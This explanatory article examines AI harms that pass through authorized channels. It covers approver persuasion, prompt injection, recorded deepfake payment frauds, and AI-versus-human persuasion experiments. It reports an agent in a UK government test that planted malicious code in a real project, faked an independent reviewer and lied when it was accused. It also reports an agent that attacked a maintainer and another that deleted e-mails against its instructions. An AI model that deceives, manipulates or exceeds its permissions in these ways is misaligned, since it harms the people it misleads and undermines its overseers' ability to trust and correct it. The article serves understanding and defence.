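# Harms from AI that work entirely through legitimate channels and authorized actions

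## What does it mean for an AI to do harm without a breach?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm without breaking into anything. It may write the message that leads a bank customer to send money to the wrong person, advise an employee to approve a bad change, or use an e-mail account that its owner gave it in a way the owner would never have wanted. In each case, the person or program that acts has permission to do so, and the computers work as designed, with no stolen password or exploited software flaw.

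Here, a breach means getting past a technical barrier, for example with a stolen password or a software flaw. An action is authorized if the person or program taking it has permission, whatever led them to take it. Most of the difficulty lies in judging those reasons, because computer security has precise ways to determine who may do what but almost none to determine why they did it.

### Permission and purpose

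The standard account of permission comes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) describes a guard, a piece of software that stands between a request and the thing requested. The guard authenticates the requester ("Who said that?"), then checks authorization, meaning whether the requester is trusted to do that operation on that object. A log of the guard's decisions lets someone work out later what happened. *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006), a set of lecture slides, lays out the access rules in a table with columns for the person or program, the operation and the object. In one row, Jones may pay invoice 432 on account Q34.

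That table doesn't record why someone takes an action. Jones may pay because the goods arrived or because a convincing stranger told Jones to, and the guard allows both payments. The official US definitions also leave out reasons. In the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one meaning of *authorization* is the process of verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". The entry for *privilege* equates privileges with the "authorized behavior of a subject", which some authority defines and writes into rules.

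Some laws regulate purpose, which is hard to check. Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a physician may open a patient's record for treatment, research or billing, but not out of curiosity. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) worked out how much an auditor can learn about purpose from behavior alone. In their example, a hospital physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice the physician owns. The action looks the same whether the aim is diagnosis or profit.

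Their method treats purpose as a planning problem. The auditor builds a Markov decision process, a model made up of possible states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward that scores how well each action serves one purpose, such as treatment. An action is for treatment if the physician chose it while planning to achieve treatment. The auditor cannot see that planning, so they compute every best plan for treatment, discard those with redundant steps, and check whether any remaining plan includes the referral. If none does (because the first X-ray already showed the problem, for instance), the referral was not for treatment and the physician broke the rule. If at least one does, the auditor has learned only that the referral may have been for treatment. A harmful action that looks like ordinary work will usually produce this inconclusive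 result.

FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, the version of NIST's logging rules that the US government applies to cloud services, requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved. It does not require a reason for the action, though organizations may add fields of their own. For only one class of service, FedRAMP also requires "irrefutable evidence" that a particular person, or a process acting for that person, took actions such as approvals. When somebody has deceived the person who approved, this evidence proves only that the person gave the approval, which nobody disputes.

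### Three conditions and three routes

A case counts as harm without a breach when it meets three conditions:

1. Nobody broke a technical barrier.
2. Each action was within the permissions of the person or program that took it.
3. The harm passed through a decision. At some point a person or an AI system chose an action in light of what they had read or heard, and other choices were open.

An action can meet one of the first two conditions without meeting the other. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions a gym's booking interface that accepted a request to cancel another customer's reservation without checking who owned it. The request broke no barrier because there was none, but the requester had no right to cancel the booking. The third condition excludes plain malfunctions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another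 company's service and slows it down for everyone else. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as e-mail, a browser or a payment account.) The slowdown is a real harm, but it comes from a bad setting, not an error of judgment.

The second condition is ambiguous because an AI agent often holds more permission than its current task needs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe an agent that is permitted to both read and export records. A user asks it to summarize recent ones. If the agent exports the whole database instead, it passes the ordinary check because its credential covers exports, even though the request didn't call for one. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) defines an action as over-privileged when the authority it exercises, auth(*a*), is not contained in the authority *A* that the user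 granted. On that stricter reading, much of the misuse that matters would count as unauthorized. The second condition uses the looser reading, in which an action is authorized if the organization has allowed the account to take it, because that is what guards check and logs reflect. An action can be authorized in this sense even if the user did not agree to the result.

Harm of this kind travels by three routes.

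One way an AI can do harm without a breach is to persuade an approver, a person whose permission lets something happen, such as a payment, a code change or a policy. Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, including good advice. The worrying forms are deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, and manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes a human who rubber-stamps an action because an AI agent has framed it as urgent. The failure may be "formally authorized by the system's permissions" and still violate what the organization wanted from its security. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), already covers such a person, because it defines an insider threat as someone who will use authorized access to do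 harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The agency revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive.

The second route, in which software takes the approver's place, is older than modern AI. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing data. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission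 and its user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

An AI agent gets its permissions from its deployer, the person or organization that puts it to use, but its instructions may come from anything it reads. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) imagine an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant will later retrieve (prompt injection). The assistant follows them and downgrades a serious incident, and no human analyst hears of it. The attacker has not stolen credentials or exploited a server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that testers count this as a "penetration", which extends the word well beyond breaches. Their definition excludes ordinary model errors because it requires an adversary with a feasible way in.

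In the third route, an AI misuses permissions that somebody gave it, without any adversary involved. *Owner-Harm* (2026) classifies harm to the owner as direct when the agent itself is the proximate cause, and indirect when an outsider manipulates the agent into the harmful sequence of actions. This difference matters for prevention because screening what an agent reads may stop an outsider's instructions, but it does little to stop an agent that causes harm without them.

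### The clerk and the invoice

In a hypothetical case, a company receives a request to pay one of its suppliers at a new bank account. A colleague enters the new account number in the supplier's record and submits the change. The finance clerk who must approve it asks an AI assistant whether it looks right. The assistant says it does and recommends approval. The clerk approves the change, then pays the supplier's next invoice. The new account does not belong to the supplier, so the company loses the money.

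The published manuals for one common set of business software show roughly what the company's logs would hold. Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow* describes how the accounting software can hold the new account number as a proposal, show the approver the current and proposed values, and keep a history of the approval. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record for a conversation with one of its Copilot products lists the user, the time, the application, the files the assistant opened and an identifying number for each message. The record can also carry a warning flag if the software detected an attack in the user's prompt or in one of the files.

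| Step | In the logs | Not in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague submits the new bank details | The proposed change and its place in the approval process | Whether the supplier really sent the request |
| Assistant recommends approval | User, time, application, files opened, message numbers, any attack flag | The wording of the advice |
| Clerk approves | The approval, in the workflow history | Why the clerk agreed |
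| Clerk pays the invoice | Type of event, time, place, source, outcome, identity (if the company follows the NIST list) | Whether the account is the supplier's |

An investigator may still be able to read what the assistant told the clerk, because Microsoft says other compliance tools can display the data from prompts and responses. But the conversation and the payment are in different systems, and someone has to suspect the conversation before looking for it.

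Every entry in these logs is true. Nobody broke a barrier. The colleague and the clerk each did something their jobs allow, and the harm resulted from the clerk's decision to approve. This pattern is also common without AI. In business email compromise, criminals impersonate suppliers or executives by e-mail. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted $3 billion in reported losses from this crime in 2025.

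### Four variants of the same payment

The logs would look much the same whatever caused the assistant's advice, but responsibility would depend on the cause. Four variants of the case distinguish the possible causes.

**In Variant A, a fraudster uses the AI.** The fraudster owns the new account and also runs the assistant, which introduces itself to the clerk as the supplier's accounts service. The harmful aim is entirely human, and the AI is a tool. Because the advice now comes from outside the company, it appears in the company's e-mail or chat records and not in its own assistant's audit log. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI attributed just over $30 million of the 2025 losses from business email compromise, about one percent, to AI. The bureau said its AI figures could be too low, which is plausible because victims who cannot tell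 that a model wrote an e-mail cannot report that AI was involved.

**In Variant B, the deployer gave the AI a sales or cost target.** There is no fraudster this time. The colleague copied the account number from the wrong supplier's file. The clerk's employer has told the assistant to cut the cost of handling invoices, and phoning to confirm new bank details takes staff time, so the assistant plays down the need to call. The money goes to the wrong account, though nobody wanted that. *Who Owns This Agent?* puts failures like this under benign operators. Its examples are an agent told to reduce churn (the rate at which customers leave) and overbroad mandates such as "resolve all complaints".

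**Variant C: the AI lies unprompted to finish its task.** The account number is wrong for the same innocent reason, and the assistant has the ordinary job of clearing the queue of pending changes. Company rules require a phone check before approval, and the assistant falsely tells the clerk that the check has been done. No one asked it to lie or set a target that traded safety for savings. *AI Safety* summarizes a UK evaluation in which an agent behaved similarly: it created fake identities, presented malicious code as legitimate and tried to influence a real human maintainer of a software project.

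**In Variant D, the AI misleads using only true statements.** The assistant correctly tells the clerk that the request names the right invoice, that the amount matches the order and that this supplier has changed banks before, but it does not mention that the new account is in another company's name. A reviewer who checked the answer sentence by sentence would find no error. Variant D describes how the AI does harm more than where its aim comes from, so it can combine with any of the other three variants. A fraudster's assistant can mislead this way, and so can one that is trying to meet a cost target.

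### Where the edges lie

Harm done with stolen credentials does not count as harm without a breach. If the fraudster logs in with the clerk's password and approves the change, the log shows the clerk's name, but the clerk did not make the decision, so the first condition is not met. An AI that breaks in by itself is also excluded. *AI Safety* recounts an incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in how a system renewed its access tokens and so gained administrator-level access that nobody had granted them. This was a breach regardless of the agents' goal.

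Fake identities are harder to classify. An e-mail from an invented employee of the supplier arrives through an ordinary channel and bypasses no security control, but it lies about who sent it, which is what authentication is meant to establish. Malicious attachments are also mixed cases. The clerk is authorized to open a file, but the file may contain hostile code, and Lampson noted long ago that e-mail programs would run such code with the user's privileges. What the code does next may well be a breach. The UK evaluation combined an invented identity with harmful code offered for a person to accept. A sensible approach to mixed cases is to apply the three conditions to each step separately. This avoids excusing a break-in because a person was persuaded to approve an earlier step, or overlooking the persuasion because a break-in followed.

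### Authorized, lawful and harmless

An action can be authorized and still be wrong or illegal. The physician who forwards an X-ray for profit may have full permission in the hospital's computer system and still be breaking federal law. Payment rules now name this combination. American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026* explains that Nacha, which writes the rules for the main US network for transfers between bank accounts, requires the banks that send payments to monitor for those that are unauthorized or "authorized under false pretenses". The second phrase covers business email compromise and the impersonation of suppliers, so it applies to the payment in variant A.

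An unauthorized action can also be harmless. A clerk who borrows a colleague's login to pay a genuine invoice on time acts without authorization but leaves nobody worse off. In variant B, the clerk had authority to pay, but the supplier is still out of pocket, and quite possibly no one involved broke any law.

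## What cases are on record?

In the cases with the largest documented losses, criminals used AI to impersonate someone whose instructions an approver would normally follow (variant A). There are fewer cases in which an AI system deceived people without anyone asking it to, and these have so far caused only small losses. The best documented of these happened during a British government test in July 2026.

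### Payments to impostors

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Intesa's chief executive and asking for urgent transfers for an international deal. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on a reconstruction by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, a caller who sounded like a lawyer the chairman knew personally then offered to act as intermediary. The fraudsters had apparently cloned the lawyer's voice with AI. E-mails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details, and the chairman asked the chief financial officer to start the transfers. About €95 million went abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

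The fraud relied on the chairman's authority to order a transfer and the finance department's authority to make one. The sum did not stand out, because transfers near €100 million are normal for this kind of deal at a bank that manages €450 billion. The fake chief executive had also claimed that technical problems kept Intesa from acting itself. The message, the call and the e-mails seemed to confirm one another, though they all came from the same people.

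No check stopped the money before it left. Once the alarm was raised, a bank in China immediately returned €40 million, and Milan prosecutors traced more to a bank in Portugal, which allowed Fideuram to recover it. About €36 million is still missing, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). According to Il Post, the criminals have probably converted it into bitcoin. The chairman, who is not under investigation, resigned in March for unspecified personal reasons.

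Prosecutors in New York allege that three men used a similar method to defraud many companies around the world. The US Department of Justice's press release of November 5, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), gives the total as more than $100 million, and as $129 million in its headline. Authorities arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September 2026. Extradition requests are pending, and no court has tested the allegations.

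*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that prosecutors refer to "super intelligence" in the release and artificial intelligence in the indictment. They mean software that imitates voices and faces in both. By Brinsa's summary, the targets were typically accounting staff authorized to approve large wire transfers. An e-mail in the chief executive's name introduced a secret deal. On a call that followed, AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes the face, and then a supposed outside lawyer said where to send the money. The lawyers' names generally belonged to real attorneys at real firms, so an employee who looked one up would probably have found a match. One defendant allegedly kept a script that gave employees reasons not to consult a colleague.

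The deception worked on employees at two of the banks in the indictment, but only one bank lost money. In the fall of 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank authorized a wire of about $2.85 million, which the bank's back office stopped. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million. The New York case suggests that it helps if someone who was not on the call can still hold the payment. The evidence is weak, though, because the indictment does not explain why the back office stepped in.

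It is also hard to tell how much the AI added. Business email compromise is older than voice cloning, and much of what made this scheme convincing, such as the nondisclosure agreement and the borrowed names of law firms, needed no AI.

The best-known forerunner is the 2024 fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm that lost about $25 million through its Hong Kong office. According to Il Post, an employee grew suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the finance chief confirmed the request and dispelled the employee's suspicion.

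Most attempts of this kind probably fail, and failures seldom make the news. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) is an exception. Callers allegedly used an AI-generated voice of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy business people for money to ransom journalists in the Middle East. Three targets filed complaints with prosecutors, but only one of them, an oil businessman, had paid, reportedly about €1 million. The payment was authorized because he had the right to spend his own money.

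### Copycat shops in ChatGPT's answers

In the payment frauds, the criminals ran the AI themselves, but criminals can also profit from someone else's assistant. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026. The clothing chain Next bought it and took down its separate website. Fraudsters set up imitation sites to catch customers still searching for the brand. Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found in June that ChatGPT listed some of the imitations when people asked where to shop. The case appears in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank.

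The shopper was the person persuaded, and had every right to make a purchase. RUSI gives no figure for losses. It adds that it would be wrong to suggest the chatbot promoted a scam on purpose, which also makes the case hard to classify. As in variant A, the dishonest aim was human, but the fraudsters never operated the assistant or used it to speak to the shopper. They only had to publish pages that a search would find. A shopper who would distrust an unknown website may well trust it more when an assistant recommends it, although the assistant may have done little to check it. The safeguard was an outside service, which noticed the pattern only after ChatGPT had begun recommending the sites.

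### The Matplotlib post

Agents that publish under their own accounts can pressure people more directly. In February 2026, an AI agent known as Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a post attacking the maintainer personally.

The agent had permission to publish and did not bypass any barrier. Its post attacked the character of a maintainer whose role was to approve code. Such an attack is no evidence that the code is good, so if the aim was to reverse the maintainer's decision, the post was attempted manipulation. The maintainer did not give way, but the post harmed their reputation and peace of mind. That harm is real, though it doesn't appear in any table of losses.

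The Rathbun case would be the clearest example of unprompted pressure outside a test if the agent chose the attack by itself. Outsiders cannot easily establish that, because a person set the agent up and could have steered it. An article about a research dataset of incidents from ordinary use mentions Rathbun among systems that tried to influence or pressure people (Milli Chronicle, 2026). Other entries involve no persuasion. In one, a system misused its permissions by deleting and archiving large numbers of e-mails, and then acknowledged that its instructions had forbidden this.

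### The British test of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.

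AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all on the live internet and aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent of one another.

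That effort lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, describes how the agent searched the public internet for terms from the fictional scenario and happened to find a real software project unrelated to the test. It wrongly concluded that getting its code into this project would give it a way into the simulated network. The maintainer had to approve the code before it could be added.

The agent submitted a change that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, then used a second account it had created to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found it safe. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second comment so that it "reads as independent feedback". An agent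 that was merely confused about the code would have had no reason to plan this delay.

Demir did not know that the two users were an AI, and began to doubt the warning after both accounts replied, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change and closed the request.

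The agent also tried to gain access by writing to developers under invented names, sometimes attaching malicious files, and by hiding instructions where other people's coding assistants might read and follow them. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the files. After the agent was exposed, it edited its earlier posts and described the malicious code as a leftover from private testing.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some code ran on outside systems. Demir's test briefly gave the agent control inside the isolated environment, and in another run the agent's code executed in at least 53 sealed-off containers on GitHub, which hosted the project. The agent got no further in either case.

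The incident ended because people read the code and refused it, and because AISI's security staff shut down every run within an hour of an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. No filter on what the agents wrote stopped it. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as "narrow" in several cases because it rested on human vigilance. In a different Anthropic evaluation, where no person had to approve anything, Mythos 5 published a malicious package straight to a public software library. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from a security company's scanner before the library removed it.

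AISI cautions that it tested the agents with open internet access and the filters off, unlike the conditions in which the public uses these models. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or specified which uses of the internet were off limits. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, and Gooding notes that these included the two most serious runs. Agents behaved the same way in some runs with the correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior. There were also too few events for AISI to estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

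In August AISI could not determine whether the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later rebuilt the evaluation in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. These experiments weaken the defense that the agent thought none of it was real. Anthropic did not rely on that defense. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company judged the behavior to be severe.

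Commentators disagree about how much the test setup explains the models' behavior. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Schneier read AISI's published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. That is a fair reading of the prompt, but GitHub's terms of service also applied, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity violated them. Nobody at GitHub had agreed to take part in a test.

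The three-part test for harm without a breach therefore gives different results for different steps of the incident.

| Step in the most serious run | Did it break a barrier? | Was it within permissions? | Did it pass through a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes online and opens accounts under invented names | In part: it used Tor to get around some GitHub restrictions | AISI allowed internet access, but some of the activity violated GitHub's terms | Yes, the agent's own |
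| The invented users press the maintainer to accept the change | No | Yes for the maintainer, who may accept changes | Yes, the maintainer's |
| The hidden code runs on users' computers (the plan, which failed) | Yes | No | No further decision about the hidden code |

Only the middle step is a clear example of persuading an approver, and its purpose was to make a breach possible. The case is closest to variant C in motive, because the agent lied to finish a task and nobody had told it to lie. But its task was already to attack a simulated network, so moving to a real attack was a smaller departure from its instructions than lying about a phone check would be for an office assistant.

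### What the counts measure

Published totals are a poor guide to how common such cases are. RUSI cites Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting agency, which recorded a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports "where AI has been actively identified as an enabler to the fraud". AI-assisted fraud may not have grown as much. A case is counted only if someone reports it and someone notices the AI, and both may become more likely as the public hears more about deepfakes. The count can also be too low, as the FBI said of its own AI figures. Without the starting number, we also can't tell from the percentage how many reports there were.

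Incident trackers have a different weakness. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news stories as AI incidents or hazards and summarizes them with AI. Its entry on the British test, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), wrongly states that a British government lab developed the AI. Another entry, *AI-Powered Chatbots Used in Sophisticated Investment Scams on Messaging Apps in Italy* (2026), rests on a warning from the consumer group Codacons about chatbots that lure people into fake investments. The warning may well be right, but it describes a type of fraud rather than a particular event with a known victim and loss. Adding up such entries therefore combines unlike things. The British test alone could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions.

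The total amount of money lost depends heavily on a few large cases. The transfers from Fideuram came to about $108 million, more than three times the reported business email compromise losses that the FBI attributed to AI for 2025. Large cases also become public late. The press learned of the Fideuram fraud seven months after it happened, and prosecutors announced the New York charges about two years after the e-mail to the investment bank. Any count for a recent year is therefore likely to rise.

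How people find these cases also affects which kinds are on record. A company that has lost millions knows something went wrong, so variant A frauds tend to come out eventually. Unprompted deception may leave no visible loss, and AISI found it by going through the transcripts of all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but few companies examine their assistants' conversations as closely. None of the cases above clearly matches variant B, in which a sales or cost target leads the assistant to mislead, or variant D, in which it misleads with true statements, and a clerk who receives such advice would have little reason to report it.

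## How well do AI systems persuade people?

Unlike incident records, experiments can show how often misleading advice works, because researchers choose what the AI argues for and can compare people who heard the argument with similar people who did not. In most of the large experiments, AI systems persuaded people better than human opponents did, even when the AI argued for something false or costly. None of these experiments tested approvers at work.

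The results measure efficacy, or how often people's beliefs or actions change. They don't show how often a model would try to mislead someone unprompted, because the researchers told each model which belief or action to promote. They also don't separate manipulation from honest argument, which a Google DeepMind study has tried to do.

### Against debaters and canvassers

The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first posted in June and revised in November. The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They preregistered the experiments, recording the design and main analyses before collecting data.

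In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved opinion by about 13 points on average, more than any group of human persuaders did.

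| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

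Everyone except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The fourth experiment measured action by having Claude Opus 4.6 compete with professional canvassers to solicit donations to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the canvassers had to type everything. The participants were also strangers to them, and people who already know and trust a persuader might respond differently.

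Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would matter for a policy decision months away, but not for a payment that a clerk approves within minutes of reading the advice.

### More information, faster

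The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues ran two tests to see whether these differences explained the AI's lead.

In one experiment, researchers coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practice against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had changed minds, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

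When researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words sent after about 90 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is good evidence that its advantage came from supplying more information faster, and it makes slowing AI messages a plausible safeguard.

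The test changed speed and length together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Participants also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, but their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much.

A larger experiment supports the same explanation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and assigned persuasion strategies at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to reframe the argument around the listener's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive.

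Claims do not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A finance clerk with enough time can check claims about an invoice against company records. But a large number of claims could mislead the clerk even when all of them are true, as in variant D, if an assistant lists a dozen accurate details and the clerk does not notice that one is missing.

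### Toward wrong answers

Most policy questions have no agreed answer, so a change of opinion does not show that anyone ended up worse off. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version is cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) instead used quiz questions with known answers. In the main experiment, 888 people earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

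People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did. Claude also had the larger effect when arguing for the right answer, raising accuracy to 82%, compared with 78% for humans.

The advantage depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 significantly outperformed humans only when arguing for wrong answers, which people accepted 35% of the time, compared with 28% when humans argued for them. It had no significant advantage overall or when arguing for correct answers. This comparison is weaker than the original one because the human results came from the earlier experiment. Both models date from late 2024, so neither result is a good estimate of what current models can do.

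On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed it less afterward, but there was no such change among people who did the same with a human partner.

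This suggests that people can learn to distrust an AI that misleads them. But the quiz made this unusually easy, because the AI gave bad advice on about half the questions. Users of an AI office assistant that is nearly always right have few chances to notice bad advice.

Liu and colleagues suggest that confident wording helped Claude persuade people, since it used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" at a higher rate than the humans did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, however, the AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for the difference did not reduce the AI's lead. The information explanation has better support, at least for long policy discussions.

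### The worse of two funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a payment decision. Participants first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

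Someone who invests *x* units each time therefore ends up with an amount proportional to (*x* − 2) × 0.91 from one provider and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 from the other. Whatever the market does, the provider with the cheaper purchases is better only for investments below about 67 units. Every participant therefore had one strictly worse option, but needed some arithmetic to identify it.

Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better of two providers. The researchers then told a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the two, and let participants question it. The share choosing the better provider was 87% when the chatbot promoted that provider and 34% when it promoted the worse one, almost 30 percentage points lower than without advice. The researchers had given the chatbot no persuasion tactics, and participants most often sent it just one message.

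In another version, the chatbot appeared as the service of the participant's bank, and participants learned that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. This setup resembles variant B, in which the deployer's goal leads an assistant to mislead. The disclosure made no detectable difference, and 35% chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the worse provider. A more specific warning might work better, since the notice did not identify which provider would earn the bank its bonus. However, Greubel and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which explicit labels on sponsored products did not significantly help either.

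Good judgment gave limited protection against bad advice. Among participants who had invested 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did so when a neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse provider. Some of the 88% may have just picked the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them. Among participants for whom the lower percentage fee was the wrong choice, only 28% chose correctly without advice.

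Chatbots had a clearer advantage over lay human advisers than over professionals. When the adviser promoted the worse provider, 35% of participants advised by chatbots still chose correctly, compared with 49% of those advised by laypeople and 38% of those advised by people who reported working as financial advisers. The results for chatbots and professionals were not reliably different, but the professional group was small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. The chatbots tended to write longer replies than the humans, but this explained little of their advantage. The amount of information may therefore matter less for a brief recommendation than for a long debate.

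Under the experiment's payment rules, a participant who invested the full 100 units lost only about six pence on average by choosing the wrong provider. People who would check the arithmetic on their pension may not check it when so little money is at stake.

### Does it help to know the person?

An AI might be more persuasive if it knows enough about each person to choose the argument most likely to work on them, but the evidence conflicts. In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's existing views and, in some tests, demographic details. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to.

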